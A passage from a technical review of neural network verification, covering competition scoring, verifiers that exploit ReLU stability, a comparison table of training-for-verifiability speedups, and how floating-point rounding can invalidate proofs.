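The 2022 figure may no longer describe the competition. In 2026, the benchmarks included one called "challenging certified training" and one built with ReluSplitter, the tool that adds unstable neurons. However, the scoring still barely measures speed. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its time limits, which may total at most six hours. A verifier receives the same points whether it answers in one second or just before the limit. With a limit of 216 seconds, training that cut the time for every query from 200 seconds to 2 would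 not change the score.

In more recent results from Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN with its usual branching rule solved 617 queries on six networks, and 411 of these were proofs that needed branch-and-bound. On the CIFAR-10 residual network, only 19 of the 59 solved queries were such proofs. The six networks are not a random sample of the competition's benchmarks, so these results cannot be used to update the 90% figure. They show that even a deliberately challenging selection can contain many queries that involve no difficult proof.

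### How verifiers use stability themselves

Verifiers have also become better at finding stable neurons, which could reduce the benefit of training for stability. NeuralSAT finds them without changing the network. It represents each neuron's on/off state by a Boolean variable and alternates between choosing a state and working out the consequences. A separate component computes bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is, NeuralSAT records a clause, as the SAT solvers for binarized networks do.

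Duong and colleagues illustrate their extension, VeriStable, on a network with four hidden neurons. The task is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second:

1. Initial bounds put the difference between the outputs at no less than −0.1663, which proves nothing.
2. Linear programming raises this to −0.0942 and shows that one neuron is always on. The 16 possible combinations of states fall to 8.
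3. VeriStable splits a second neuron. When that neuron is off, the difference is at least 0.0001, so no counterexample exists on that branch.
4. VeriStable records that the neuron must be on in any counterexample, which leaves 4 combinations, and continues with the other branch.

Davis and colleagues use trial splits to find neurons that are stable everywhere. Suppose a neuron has bounds [−0.5, 2], and a trial split on another neuron tightens them to [0.1, 2] on one branch and [0.3, 1.5] on the other. The two branches cover every allowed input, so the first neuron is always on, and the verifier can keep this result even if it then splits on a different neuron. Using such results in Marabou cut the average time on one benchmark from 148 to 115 seconds but did not change the number of queries solved on another.

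These techniques can shrink the advantage of stable training without removing it. For example, if an ordinary network has 60 unstable neurons, a trained one has 20, and every split settles one neuron, the worst-case searches have 2⁶⁰ and 2²⁰ branches, a ratio of about a trillion. With a better verifier that settles four neurons per split, the searches have 2¹⁵ and 2⁵ branches, and the ratio falls to about a thousand.

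### Whether the gains survive better verifiers

Verifiers have improved substantially on ordinary networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the α,β-CROWN team's claim that a new method of tightening bounds during the search more than halved the total time for verifying Lyapunov functions. NeuralSAT came second in that competition, and its developers emphasise that it works without tuning for individual benchmarks.

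Zhou and colleagues tested their cutting planes on seven mostly adversarially trained networks. On the MNIST network, verified accuracy rose from 71.0% with β-CROWN to 75.5% with the cutting planes, against an upper bound of 76.5% on verified accuracy. The new verifier therefore closed most of the gap that training the network to be easier to verify could have closed. On one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks, it raised verified accuracy from 47.5% to 54.5%, but the upper bound was 65.0%, so 10.5% of the images remained undecided.

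A better verifier might resolve the images on which verification of the MNIST control network timed out at ε = 0.1 in the early results, and so erase the RS network's lead in verified accuracy. Even then, it could verify the RS network faster than the control.

Stable training still helped when the verifier changed from the 2018 MILP program to the three tools that Xu and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether the gains are still as large with the 2026 verifiers. Neither Davis and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compare stability-trained networks with ordinary ones, and no one appears to have rerun the earlier comparisons with the newer verifiers.

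Rerunning the study would be practical because Xu and colleagues have published their training framework, Octopus, and the whole study took 1,858 hours of training and 1,052 hours of verification.

### Speedups across studies

The table compares results from the earlier sections. "Total" means that the time includes building the MILP.

| Method and study | Baseline | Data | Verifier | Speedup | Change in test accuracy | Accuracy matched? |
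|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-weight pruning, Xiao and colleagues | ℓ1-regularised network | MNIST, 0.1 | MILP | 3.3× total | −0.01 points | nearly |
| ReLU pruning, Xiao and colleagues | weight-pruned network | MNIST, 0.1 | MILP | 1.9× total | −0.05 points | nearly |
| RS loss, Xiao and colleagues | ReLU-pruned network | MNIST, 0.1 | MILP | 2.9× total | −0.26 points | no |
| RS loss, Xiao and colleagues | ReLU-pruned network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MILP | 2.6× total | −10.2 points | no |
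| RS loss, Xu and colleagues | ordinary network | MNIST, small radii | MN-BaB | 14× | no loss | yes, by selection |
| NBC, Liu and colleagues | adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 2/255, medium network | α,β-CROWN | 1.9× | −0.4 points | yes, by fine-tuning |
| Grafting half the ReLUs, Chen and colleagues | adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 2/255, four layers | α,β-CROWN | 3.3× | −5.9 points | no |
| Bound-width penalty, Tsay | ℓ1 penalty | facility location, 75 sites | Gurobi | 5× | same prediction loss | yes, by selection |
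| Threshold penalty, Jia and Rinard | binarized network without it | MNIST, 0.3 | MiniSatCS | over 400,000× | −2.6 points | no |

The speedups can't be ranked against each other because their baselines differ so much. The first three rows are successive steps on the same architecture. Together, these steps cut the total time from 101 to 5.5 seconds per image, about 18-fold, and lowered test accuracy by 0.32 points. RS loss by itself contributed a factor of 2.9, but a study that compared only the first and last networks could have reported the 18-fold speedup for the whole procedure.

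The baseline is also why the speedup listed for Tsay's bound-width penalty is only a factor of 5. Compared with no penalty at all, the speedup would be a factor of more than 6,000.

Timeouts affect several of the rows, and probably hide part of the gain from Jia and Rinard's threshold penalty and from NBC.

### Rounding errors and exactness

Exact verifiers are exact in real arithmetic, but most verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, whose limited precision means that the order of operations can change the result. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first would leave 1.

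Such errors matter when a bound is close to zero. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.000001 on the margin and the accumulated rounding error could be 0.00001, the true margin may be negative and the proof may be wrong. Similarly, an apparent counterexample may satisfy the property when the network runs on different hardware.

MILP solvers add another source of error because they accept small violations of their constraints. For example, a solver may accept a = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint h ≤ u·a then allows an "off" neuron to output as much as 0.01 if u is 1,000, but only 0.00001 if u is 1. Training that narrows the bounds can therefore make an MILP proof more reliable as well as faster. But sparse networks led Marabou to report false proofs in the pruning experiments of Guidotti and colleagues, so easier networks are not necessarily less prone to numerical errors.

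A verifier can keep its proofs valid despite floating-point error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This makes the bounds slightly looser, so a property with a tiny margin may remain undecided. PyRAT's developers state that their tool, which came third in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, maintains floating-point soundness.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of a related problem. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the input constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. The judges might have had to accept both one verifier's proof of the property and another's counterexample to it.

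Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still receives its points, but the judges do not use the result to penalise another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has limited precision, so borderline cases can depend on how the software computes the network's output.

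A verifier loses 150 points for an incorrect answer, but the judges can identify a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. Agreement between verifiers is reassuring, but they may share an error. Anyone who claims exactness for a safety-critical network should therefore state which arithmetic the proof covers and whether the verifier accounts for rounding, both in its own calculations and in the network's.
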